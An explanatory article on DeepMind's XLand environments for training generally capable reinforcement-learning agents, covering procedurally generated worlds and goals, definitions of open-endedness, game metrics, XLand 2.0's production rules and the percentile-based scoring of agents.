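# XLand and similar open-ended 3D worlds for training and testing AI agents

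## What XLand is and the ideas behind it

XLand is a simulated 3D environment in which AI agents learn by playing games that a computer program generates. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced it on July 27, 2021. In one game, a red player and a blue player share a walled arena with coloured floors and loose objects. Red earns reward while the purple sphere is near the black pyramid. Blue earns reward while it can see red or is standing on the orange floor. The game lasts two minutes. Neither player has access to the other's goal, and nobody has ever shown red how to find or carry a sphere.

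*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team of 17 at DeepMind, describes XLand and the agents trained in it. One game in XLand may have nothing in common with the next except the controls, the physics and the stock of shapes and colours. The team wanted a single agent that could play an unfamiliar game reasonably well at the first attempt. This was hard in 2021 because of how such agents learn.

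### Learning from reward

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward measures how well the agent is doing. XLand divides the red player's two minutes into 900 timesteps. At each timestep, the agent, which is the learning system that controls red, receives an observation consisting of a first-person image, a reading of whether it is holding something, and a statement of its own goal. It responds with an action, such as moving, turning or picking something up. The reward for that timestep is 1 if the purple sphere is near the black pyramid and 0 if not. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In XLand the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward the agent can expect to collect.

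The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$, $T$ is 900, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that chance decides. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, say, a reward on the last timestep is worth about 41% of a reward on the first. An XLand agent would have a reason to hurry even without discounting, since the goal pays again at every timestep in which it holds.

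Red cannot see through walls or behind its own back, a limitation researchers call partial observability. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal definition, in which the environment has a full state, a function computes an observation from that state, and the policy gets only the observation. Memory partly compensates for this limited view. A policy that takes in the whole history of a game can go back to a pyramid it passed a minute ago and change its behaviour as it gathers evidence about the situation.

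In the 2021 design, the agent does not observe its reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to update the weights, but the agent has to work out from the image whether the sphere is near enough to the pyramid.

### Memorising levels

The usual benchmarks of the 2010s, including Atari games, tested an agent in the same environment it had trained in. An agent can do well on such a test by overfitting, which means fitting the levels it has seen so closely that it fails on others. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will do elsewhere. The alternative is to measure zero-shot generalisation, which is performance on a new task at the first attempt, with no further training.

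Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply, and tested each on levels it had never seen. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The agent with the unlimited supply, which had met about two million different levels by the end of training, did best.

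Designing two million levels by hand is impractical, so researchers use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from rules and random numbers. A new random seed gives a new layout with very little extra work. The same laboratory, OpenAI, then extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. Using Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before the gap between training and test performance closed. They also tried the older method of training agents on one fixed sequence of levels. These agents appeared competent over the first several levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

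*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that generated levels prevent overfitting to a fixed set of levels, but that agents can overfit to the generator's distribution instead. Kirk and colleagues argue that if the experimenter controls only a random seed, it is hard to trace a failure on a new level to any particular feature of it. They recommend combining generation with factors that the experimenter can set by hand. They add that "generalisation" is a class of problems. One is doing well on new samples from the training generator, and another, usually harder, is doing well on tasks from a different source. XLand's designers tested for both, with a large set of generated tasks and 42 written by hand.

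### One agent for many games

The goal in every CoinRun level is to get the coin. The field's best results were limited in the same way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, beat the champion programs at chess, shogi and Go starting from only the rules, but it learned each game in a separate training run and couldn't use what it learned in one to play another. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes the same limitation in the company's agents for StarCraft II, a strategy game, and Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags.

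The Capture the Flag agents generalised well, but their training did not address this problem. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained them on randomly generated maps and tested them on maps that neither they nor their human opponents had seen. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional games testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games. The agents could handle new maps, new opponents and human teammates, but the goal was the same in every match, and they had no input for specifying a different one.

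In 2021, DeepMind attributed agents' failure to generalize to a shortage of training data, counting each task as one data point. If an agent needs thousands of levels to learn CoinRun rather than particular CoinRun levels, it may need a vast number of games to learn game-playing rather than a particular game. The CoinRun and Procgen results make this plausible but don't establish it, because those benchmarks vary the layout and not the goal. XLand tested the idea by generating goals as well as terrain. It builds the goals from simple statements such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid" and gives the agent its goal as part of the observation, so a single policy can pursue a different goal in each game.

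"Play", in the title of DeepMind's announcement, means learning across many games from experience that the agents generate themselves, with no recordings of human players to imitate. Their opponents and partners are mostly other trained agents. Stooke and colleagues also use the word more loosely, describing an agent that "plays with the objects" when it has no ready solution, moving cubes around until their arrangement fits its goal. The team still shaped the result by choosing the shapes, the gadgets, the physical relations that can be used in goals and the criteria for a good training task.

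### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-ended" comes from the study of artificial life and of biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without any fixed target. Researchers use the term in different ways. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it for algorithms with the potential to keep creating new and increasingly complex capabilities without bound. The XLand team used it for a training process that keeps changing the tasks as the agent improves, so that the agent never runs out of things to learn. DeepMind called this process only "potentially" open-ended, limited by the variety of the environment and the capacity of the network.

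A precise definition came three years later from the same laboratory. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, moves in Go or successive versions of an agent, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to time $t$. The system is novel if

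$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict than what has come so far. The system is learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that having seen more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if and only if it is both.

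Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays uniform random noise. An observer can learn the statistics of the noise, but after that the set offers nothing new. Someone switches the second at intervals to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. It stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition deliberately depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could surprise a mouse without teaching it anything, while an engineering student would learn a great deal from them.

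Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in 2023, as open-ended under the definition. It was trained in XLand 2.0, the successor to XLand, which has some 25 billion possible tasks. The artifacts are the versions of the agent saved during training, and the observer is a person trying to predict what each version will be able to do. The sequence is novel because the agent's capabilities keep growing, and learnable because training moves from easier tasks to harder ones in an order that a person can follow. Hughes and colleagues do not consider AdA general, since all its skills belong to one simulated domain.

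On a strict reading, an open-ended system must keep producing novelty forever. AdA did not meet that condition, because its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues therefore call the agent "finitely" open-ended, with a horizon of about one month, and expect that ten times the computation would almost certainly have exhausted its novelty. They blame the two limits that DeepMind had named in 2021, the richness of the task space and the size of the network. Their judgement seems right, but it is based on published training results, and nobody scored the predictions of actual observers.

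Other work has adopted the definition; *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is one example. But Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing policies that are both novel and learnable without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward, and calling an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep raising that amount in proportion to time. So far they have worked this out only for bandits, very simple environments in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a reward. A bandit with finitely many actions is never open-ended by their definition, because identifying one action from a finite list takes a bounded amount of information. Their definition doesn't settle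 whether XLand is open-ended. Their objection also has less force there than elsewhere, because the novelty that Hughes and colleagues point to in AdA consists of tasks the agent could not do before.

### Predecessors and relatives

Most of XLand's ingredients existed by 2020. *DeepMind Lab*, by Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016), introduced a platform for first-person 3D tasks built on the engine of the shooter Quake III Arena. Most of its example levels had fixed maps, but one type built a new maze for every episode. The Capture the Flag agents of 2018 played a modified version of the same shooter, in a population of 30 that served as one another's teammates and opponents. The first two authors of that work, Max Jaderberg and Wojciech Czarnecki, went on to conceive XLand. POET, developed at Uber, was an algorithm that generated its own problems. It evolved obstacle courses for a two-legged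 walker in a two-dimensional world, trained a walker for each course, and moved a walker to another course whenever it did better there than the walker already assigned to it. POET solved some courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI had agents play hide and seek, where the difficulty came from the opponents. The reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom, yet the two teams went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, in which hiders walled themselves in with boxes and seekers fetched ramps to get over the walls. The researchers expected the sequence to end at the fourth round, when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, but the seekers then found a way to ride on top of a box. Procgen's designers had argued for training agents on generated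 levels and testing them on different ones. XLand combined these ideas and varied the goal as well. Its designers kept hide and seek and Capture the Flag out of training so that they could use them as tests.

Several related environments and agents have followed XLand. XLand 2.0, from 2023, adds rules that transform objects when they meet, which an agent has to discover by experiment. OpenXLand is an open-source environment in the style of XLand, built on the commercial game engine Unity. XLand-MiniGrid keeps the goals and rules but replaces the 3D physics with a flat grid, so it takes far less compute to run. Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network instead of a hand-written simulator to generate the playable world. SIMA 2, also from Google DeepMind, is an agent built on the language model Gemini that follows instructions in commercial video games and in worlds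 that Genie generates.

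## How an XLand task is built

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting state of the 3D space, the game gives each player a goal, and the co-players are the players that the learning agent does not control. Stooke and colleagues write a task for $n$ players as

$$\mathbf{x} = \big(\mathbf{w},\ (g_1,\dots,g_n),\ (\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the world, $g_i$ is the goal of player $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that player's policy. The policies start at 2 because the agent itself plays as player 1. Changing any one component gives a new task, so the same game in the same arena against a better opponent counts as a different task.

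### Worlds

A world is a rectangular arena with a wall on each side. A grid divides it into cells, and each cell holds a tile: a flat piece of floor at one of six heights, a ramp or a diagonal piece. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse lays the tiles. It picks a cell, draws a tile for it at random, then adjusts the odds for the remaining cells to follow the rules on which tiles can sit side by side, so that a ramp, for instance, leads somewhere. It repeats this until the grid is full. The generator then takes the largest connected region of floor as the playable area, stretches the tiles by a random amount and sets the lighting.

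The loose objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs of varying size, in black, purple or yellow. A physics engine moves them, so a sphere that starts on a slope rolls down it. A game has up to three players (blue, red and green), each with one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which the target reappears where it began the game. A tagged player can therefore lose far more than three seconds if it was about to deliver a cube on the far side of the arena.

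Each world is an exact starting state, so an agent that plays the same world twice finds everything in the same place. The generator can also make a near copy of an existing world, or alter a world so that every object and floor colour mentioned in a game is present and exposed.

Even when the goal is simple, the world determines most of what the agent has to do. Suppose the goal is to be near the purple sphere. If the agent starts beside the sphere, it only has to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the agent has to search, and it will search faster if it remembers which paths it has tried. If the sphere is rolling away, the agent has to intercept it or, with the right gadget, freeze it.

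### Predicates and goals

Goals are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the physical state. XLand uses four relations:

- *near(a, b)* is true if the two are at most a metre apart. A player is 1.65 metres tall.
- *see(a, b)* is true, when *a* is a player, if *b* appears in its field of view. For two objects, it is true if nothing blocks the line between their centres.
- *on(a, b)* is true if a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
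- *hold(a, b)* is true if a player is holding the object with its beam. Two players can hold the same object at once.

These relations apply to nine objects, the labels "me" and "opponent", and the floor colours, giving 212 distinct predicates: 18 for holding, 54 for nearness, 74 for seeing and 66 for floors. The paper's text mentions five floor colours, but its list of predicates has six, and only six gives the total of 212. Worlds also contain slabs, but no predicate refers to them.

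A goal is a list of options, any one of which is enough. Each option is a list of predicates, or negated predicates, that must all hold together. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, and it can express any combination of "and", "or" and "not". With $k$ options, and $n_i$ predicates in option $i$, a goal is

$$g = \bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\bigwedge_{j=1}^{n_i}\phi_{ij}\Big),$$

and the reward in state $s$ is

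$$r_g(s) = \max_{i}\ \min_{j}\ \phi_{ij}(s),$$

where each $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every predicate in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. A blue player whose goal is to see red or stand on the orange floor has two options of one predicate each. It earns 1 for doing either and still only 1 for doing both.

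The formula depends only on the current state, so a goal can require the sphere to be near the pyramid but cannot require an agent to visit the pyramid before the sphere. XLand's successor adds a way to build sequences, described at the end of this section.

### Three games as formulas

Hide and seek needs one predicate per player:

$$g_1 = \text{see(me, opponent)}, \qquad g_2 = \neg\,\text{see(opponent, me)}.$$

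The labels "me" and "opponent" are relative to the player who has the goal. The seeker's "me" is the hider's "opponent", so both goals refer to the same fact, and exactly one of the two players earns reward at every timestep.

In capture the cube, each player wants the same black cube on its own floor and off the other player's:

$$g_1 = \text{on(black cube, blue floor)} \wedge \neg\,\text{on(black cube, red floor)},$$
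$$g_2 = \text{on(black cube, red floor)} \wedge \neg\,\text{on(black cube, blue floor)}.$$

The third game is a version of rock-paper-scissors, which the team calls XRPS. Both players have the same goal, with three options:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rock} &= \text{hold(me, yellow)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., yellow)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., purple)}\\
\text{paper} &= \text{hold(me, purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., black)}\\
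\text{scissors} &= \text{hold(me, black)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., black)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opp., yellow)}
\end{aligned}$$

A purple sphere beats a yellow one, black beats purple and yellow beats black. If both players hold the same colour, neither scores. Unlike playground rock-paper-scissors, the game continues for two minutes, so a player can see what its opponent has picked up, drop its own sphere and go for the one that beats it. The opponent can do the same, so it is worth guarding a sphere as well as holding one.

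### Co-players and what each player observes

Mathematically, a co-player is part of the agent's environment, because its actions help determine what happens next, as gravity does. Every multiplayer task is therefore also a single-player learning problem. But the co-player's behaviour can change what the agent should do. Suppose two players have the same goal, to hold the purple sphere or the yellow one. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the agent may do better to stay out of sight or tag first.

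A game lasts 900 timesteps, and the agent acts 7.5 times a second. At each timestep it receives a first-person image of 72 by 96 pixels, its goal, its previous action, and readings of its own acceleration and of any object it is holding. It cannot see the other players' goals, so it has to infer them by watching the players. It also cannot see its reward. During training, a separate part of the network receives the last reward and estimates future reward, but the agent does not use this estimate when choosing actions.

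The network receives the goal as a small matrix of 1s, 0s and −1s, along with codes for the predicates. The matrix marks which predicates each option contains and whether they are negated. DeepMind's announcement describes the goal as text, but the agents never received it in that form, so they needed no knowledge of English. An action has six parts: moving forward or back, stepping sideways, turning, looking up or down, grabbing, and using the gadget. Together they allow 2,100 combinations.

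### Measuring a game

There were too many games to sort by playing each one, so the designers sorted them by counting predicate states. A predicate state is one combination of true and false values for all the predicates in a game, and $N$ is the number of combinations that can occur.

Exploration difficulty, written $\kappa$, is the share of predicate states in which nobody earns reward. Cooperativeness is the number of states in which every player earns reward, divided by the number in which at least one does. Competitiveness is one minus cooperativeness:

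$$\kappa = \frac{\#\{\text{nobody rewarded}\}}{N}, \qquad \text{coop} = \frac{\#\{\text{everybody rewarded}\}}{\#\{\text{somebody rewarded}\}}, \qquad \text{comp} = 1-\text{coop}.$$

Take a game in which player 1 has the goal *hold(me, yellow sphere)* and player 2 has the goal *near(me, yellow pyramid)*. Two predicates give four states:

| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
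|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Neither player earns reward in one of the four states, so the difficulty is 1/4. At least one player earns reward in the other three states, and both do in one of those three, so cooperativeness is 1/3 and competitiveness is 2/3.

The competitiveness score is odd because these players have no reason to compete. One can hold the sphere while the other stands by the pyramid for the whole two minutes. The score measures how often one goal is met without the other when every state counts equally, and it does not account for how the physical world links the goals. Difficulty has the same weakness, since it equals the chance that nobody scores if each predicate is an independent coin toss. That is a poor guide when the pyramid is on top of a plateau.

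The definitions give sensible results for the games above, though not always the published ones. Hide and seek has two states and one player scores in each, so its difficulty is 0 and its competitiveness is 1. In XRPS, if each player holds at most one sphere, there are 16 states. Nobody scores in four of them (both players empty-handed, or both with the same colour), which gives the published difficulty of 1/4. In capture the cube, nobody scores in two of the four states, when the cube is on neither floor or touches both. This gives a difficulty of 1/2, but Stooke and colleagues print 1/4.

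Balance is meant to capture whether one player has a built-in advantage. The designers assume that colour makes no difference to how hard a predicate is to satisfy, so they recolour the objects in the goals in every possible way and take the highest cooperativeness that results:

$$\text{bal}(G) = \max_{\xi}\ \text{coop}(\xi(G)),$$

where $\xi$ ranges over the recolourings. Say player 1 wants the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere, and player 2 wants it near the purple sphere. Recolour the sphere in player 2's goal and the goals become identical. Cooperativeness rises to 1, and the game counts as perfectly balanced. For this to work, the recolouring has to apply to one player's goal at a time, since recolouring both alike only renames the objects.

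The published balance scores are hard to reproduce. The sphere-and-pyramid game in the table gets 7/15 with no derivation. Hide and seek gets 1/3, although it has no objects to recolour and a cooperativeness of 0. The team used balance for rough sorting, and it is best treated that way.

### Vastness, smoothness and diversity

The designers wanted a vast task space, so that an agent could not memorise it. They also wanted it to be smooth, so that small steps would lead from easy tasks to hard ones, and diverse, so that many small steps would lead to new kinds of task.

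*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* gives a lower bound on the number of possible worlds, because an exact count was too hard. It counts terrain layouts in which every ramp connects properly and at least half the arena is mutually reachable. In an arena of 9 by 9 tiles, taking every second tile in each direction leaves a 5 by 5 grid. Giving each of those tiles one of six heights allows $6^{25}$, or about $2.8\times10^{19}$, arrangements. In a random sample of 200,000, about 0.07% could be joined with ramps and drops so that a player could get from any tile to any other. That leaves about $2\times10^{16}$ layouts, in line with the paper's figure of more than $10^{16}$. According to the paper, its figure already allows for the eight rotations and reflections of a square, but by this arithmetic that correction would reduce it to about $2.5\times10^{15}$.

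The count of games works similarly. Two goals can look different on paper and still pay in exactly the same states. "See the purple sphere or don't see it" and "hold the yellow cube or don't hold it" both pay all the time. To avoid counting such duplicates, the designers considered goals in which no predicate appears twice, and assumed that the predicates can be satisfied independently. With $n_a$ predicates including negations, $n_o$ options per goal, $n_c$ predicates per option and $n$ players, the number of distinct games is at least

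$$\frac{1}{n!}\left[\frac{1}{n_o!}\prod_{i=1}^{n_o}\binom{n_a/2 - i\,n_c}{n_c}2^{n_c}\right]^n.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose an option's predicates, the power of two counts the ways to negate them, and the factorials remove duplicates that differ only in order. For two players, three options of three predicates and about 200 predicates, Stooke and colleagues report more than $10^{37}$ games. The formula gives about $2\times10^{34}$ if the 200 includes negations and about $10^{40}$ if, as in the published list, it doesn't, and in either case an agent could play only a tiny fraction of the games.

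Smoothness can be proved for games. The distance between two goals is the share of predicate states in which one gives a reward and the other doesn't. If an edit to one player's goal changes the reward in 5% of states, the game's difficulty changes by at most 0.05. Its competitiveness changes by at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times the distance, where $\kappa$ is the game's difficulty, so for a game with difficulty 1/4 the limit is about 0.067.

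The evidence for worlds is experimental. The team applied up to 30 local changes to a set of 9 by 9 terrains and compared the lengths of the shortest paths before and after, along with a measure borrowed from electrical circuits that accounts for alternative routes. Small changes in terrain mostly produced small changes in both.

The best behaviour may not change smoothly as a task changes. For example, removing one ramp can cut off the only route to a goal. DeepMind's announcement presents it as a strength that small changes to a task's components can greatly change the challenge.

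The team proved that editing the goals of any two-player game can produce any level of competitiveness that is numerically possible. But none of 1,000 random games with one, two or three options had an extreme value of competitiveness or balance. This makes sense, because a fully competitive game needs two goals that contradict each other, and random predicates rarely contradict each other.

The generator searches for a game with a target competitiveness and balance. It starts from three random predicates and recoloured copies of them, arranges them into two goals, and then tries small edits, such as negating a predicate or copying an option from one player's goal to the other's. It keeps the edit that brings the game closest to the target, and repeats this until it reaches the target or no edit brings it closer. It runs the whole search ten times and takes the best result. For three players,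 it makes the third goal by mixing options from the first two and negating predicates at random.

### Limits of the counts

XLand has fewer distinct things to learn than its count of $10^{37}$ games suggests, because some games differ only in colour. The search for games is slow, so the generator recolours those it has found to make more. Shuffling the three colours separately among cubes, spheres and pyramids, as in the published example, can turn one game into up to 216. An agent that treats colours interchangeably needs the same skills for all of these versions.

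Options inflate the number of goals even more. Suppose one option is to hold the yellow sphere. There are tens of trillions of ways to add two more options of three predicates each, and each makes a formally different goal. An agent that picks up the yellow sphere and keeps holding it will do well at nearly all of them.

Games that call for different skills can have identical scores on XLand's formal measures. DeepMind's announcement describes a symmetric hide and seek in which each player wants to see the other without being seen. Its reward table has the same pattern as the one for capture the cube. In both, each player scores in one of four states, and the two never score together. The games therefore have the same difficulty and competitiveness, although one is about lines of sight and the other about carrying a cube.

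The agents also saw only a small part of the space in training. Each agent in the final generation of 2021 played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks. The space is so large that there are always unfamiliar games to test on. But an unfamiliar game may require only what the agent has already practised, which is one reason the team also wrote test tasks by hand.

### Production rules in XLand 2.0

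In the original XLand, the goals change from task to task but the physics stays the same, so an agent that has learned how spheres, ramps and gadgets behave knows the mechanics of every task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, the environment used to train AdA. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which turn some objects into others, so an agent can no longer rely on already knowing a task's mechanics.

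The idea came from Alchemy, an earlier DeepMind environment that Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed to test whether agents can learn how to learn. The player stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which ranges from −3 to +15 points. The player scores by dropping stones into the cauldron. Each potion's effect depends on a hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424, which stays fixed for ten one-minute trials and then changes.

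The chemistries all share a structure. The possible stones correspond to the eight corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone in one direction along the cube's edges. Potions come in pairs with opposite effects, so green reverses the effect of red. A player who knows this can learn a lot from dipping a stone once. Wang and colleagues calculated that near-ideal reasoning would earn about 284 points per episode, while using potions at random until a stone reached its top value would earn about 146. Their best agent earned 156. It earned 155 in a version that required no seeing or moving, so its difficulty was working out the chemistry. XLand 2.0 uses a mechanism from Alchemy and takes up this unsolved problem.

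A production rule has a condition, which is a predicate, and a list of objects to create, called spawns. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the spawns appear. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube whenever they come near each other. If the list is empty, the rule only destroys objects. In one hand-authored task, objects vanish when the player lifts them, so the player has to push them with its body. In another, they vanish when the player looks at them, so the best policy is to stare at the sky.

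The player may or may not be told the rules. XLand 2.0 has three ways of hiding them:

- It can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that some rule exists.
- It can hide an object wherever it appears in the rules, replacing it with a number. The player can tell that two rules involve the same unknown object, but not which object it is.
- It can hide the relation in a condition. The player then knows that the yellow sphere and the black cube do something together, but not whether they have to touch, come near or see each other.

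The hand-authored task "Wrong pair disappears" shows what this adds. The goal is to hold a black cube, and there is no black cube in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the player finds a yellow sphere, a black pyramid and a purple pyramid, and that two hidden rules apply:

$$\text{near(yellow sphere, black pyramid)} \rightarrow \text{black cube}$$
$$\text{near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid)} \rightarrow \text{nothing}$$

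The player has to guess which pyramid to use, because nothing in the starting scene indicates which one will produce the cube. If it carries the sphere to the black pyramid, both disappear, the cube appears, and the player can pick it up and collect reward until time runs out. If it carries the sphere to the purple pyramid instead, both disappear and nothing replaces them. The task is then unsolvable, because the sphere needed for the black pyramid is gone.

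In XLand 2.0, the agent gets another attempt. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. On the next trial the sphere is back, and an agent that remembers what happened will take it to the other pyramid. In another change from 2021, the agent observes its previous reward, so it can tell when an experiment has worked.

For a single-player task, the training generator picks a goal and then adds a chain of rules that the player must trigger to produce the objects the goal requires. These chains give XLand the sequences that the original goals could not express, so Bauer and colleagues could simplify each goal to a single predicate or its negation. They also dropped floor colours and added a relation for touching. The generator then scatters up to ten distractor objects and deliberately adds dead-end rules, which can use up something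 the player needs and produce only more distractors. Without these dead ends, an agent could get by with triggering every rule it found.

By a rough lower estimate, these ingredients allow $10^{40}$ tasks. The team drew a large pool of tasks in advance and trained agents on it. The figure of 25 billion tasks given by Hughes and colleagues presumably refers to this pool. In one experiment, the team trained agents on the same goals, rules and objects but in a single empty room, and kept the number of tasks high by varying where the objects started. In the empty room, performance began to fall once the main part of the network exceeded 42 million parameters, while with varied terrain it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The researchers tested each group on its own kind of world, so the scores are not comparable, but the trends suggest that thousands of rearrangements of one room are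 a poor substitute for varied terrain.

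## How agents are scored on tasks that cannot be compared

Two XLand tasks can have the same goal, such as being near the purple sphere, but very different maximum scores. If the player starts beside the sphere, it can collect the full 900 points by standing still. If the sphere is deep in a maze and even a perfect player needs 840 timesteps to reach it, the maximum is 60. An agent that scores 50 on both tasks has done badly on the first and nearly perfectly on the second. For most generated tasks nobody knows the maximum, so a raw score of 50 could be either poor or nearly perfect.

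### Averages and worst cases

An average over tasks gives more weight to tasks that offer more points. In the example, a tenth of the points on the easy task is more than the total available in the maze. Converting each score to a share of the task's maximum would fix this if the maximum were known, but the average would still hide failures. An agent that earns 90% on nineteen tasks and nothing on a twentieth averages 85.5%, the same as an agent that earns 85.5% on all twenty. An average also depends on how common each kind of task is, and XLand has no natural mix of tasks because its designers wanted a generally capable agent rather than one suited to a particular job.

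The opposite approach is to judge an agent by its lowest score on any task, which guarantees that it does at least that well on all the others. But the task generator sometimes produces impossible tasks. A goal may require the co-player to hold an object, and no player can force another to pick something up. Every agent scores zero on such a task, so the lowest score stays at zero however much the agent improves on other tasks. A few percent of the 2021 test tasks were impossible, including one in which a physics bug put the object out of reach.

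Stooke and colleagues wanted an agent that fails completely on as few tasks as possible and is competent on as many as possible, and they preferred broad ability to narrow skill. They argued that no single number can express all of this, so they scored agents with 51 numbers.

### Dividing by the best known score

Since the best possible score is unknown, the 2021 method substitutes the best score that a pool of existing agents can guarantee. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a goal $g$, the calculation is

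$$\text{perf}(\pi\mid g)=\min_{\text{co-players}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[R_\pi\right],\qquad \text{norm}(g)=\max_{\pi'}\ \text{perf}(\pi'\mid g),\qquad \widehat{\text{perf}}(\pi\mid g)=\frac{\text{perf}(\pi\mid g)}{\text{norm}(g)}.$$

The first expression is the agent's total reward $R_\pi$, averaged over worlds $\mathbf{w}$, against whichever co-players and co-player goals are worst for it. The second is the highest worst-case average achievable by the pool. The third divides the first by the second to give a normalised score.

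Both the minimum and the maximum are taken over mixtures, which choose among the pool's agents at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the goal is to hold the yellow sphere, and the co-player is either a tagger, which tags everyone it sees, or a grabber, which grabs spheres. Agent X averages 600 points against the tagger and 200 against the grabber. Agent Y averages 300 and 500. X can guarantee only 200 and Y only 300, but a mixture that uses X a third of the time and Y the rest averages 400 against either co-player, and no other mixture guarantees more. Dividing each agent's guaranteed score by 400 gives X a normalised score of 50% and Y 75%. The best mixtures for the two sides form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own probabilities.

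The equilibrium used to score agents is provisional. When training produces an agent that beats it, the team can add that agent to the pool and recalculate the equilibrium, so finding better agents also makes the scores more accurate.

### Percentiles and the rule for "better"

The next step is to sort an agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50. The 0th percentile is the agent's score on its worst goal, and the 50th is its median. The sorted scores also show the agent's participation, the share of tasks in which it earns any reward at all. If the first score above zero is at the 5th percentile, participation is about 95%. This is a low bar, since an agent needs only one rewarded timestep out of 900 and can get it by crossing the right floor by accident.

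Counting only the percentiles up to the median penalises specialists. An agent that plays perfectly on 40% of games and scores nothing on the rest gets zero at every one of those percentiles. The drawback is that improvement on the stronger half of an agent's tasks does not raise its score.

One agent counts as better than another only if its score is at least as high at every percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly higher at one or more. Some pairs of agents therefore have no ranking. Here is an invented example with five goals:

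| Goal | Best known score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 760 (95%) | 480 (60%) |
| 2 | 600 | 540 (90%) | 330 (55%) |
| 3 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 200 (50%) |
| 4 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 45 (45%) |
| 5 | 40 | 0 (0%) | 16 (40%) |

With five goals, the lowest score is the 0th percentile, the second lowest is the 25th and the middle one is the 50th. Agent A's normalised scores at these percentiles are 0%, 10% and 80%, and agent B's are 40%, 45% and 50%. B is ahead at the two lower percentiles and A is ahead at the median, so neither counts as better. Ranking by average would put A first, whether using raw points (326 against 214) or normalised scores (55% against 50%), while ranking by lowest score would put B first. A third agent with 40%, 45% and 80% would be better than both.

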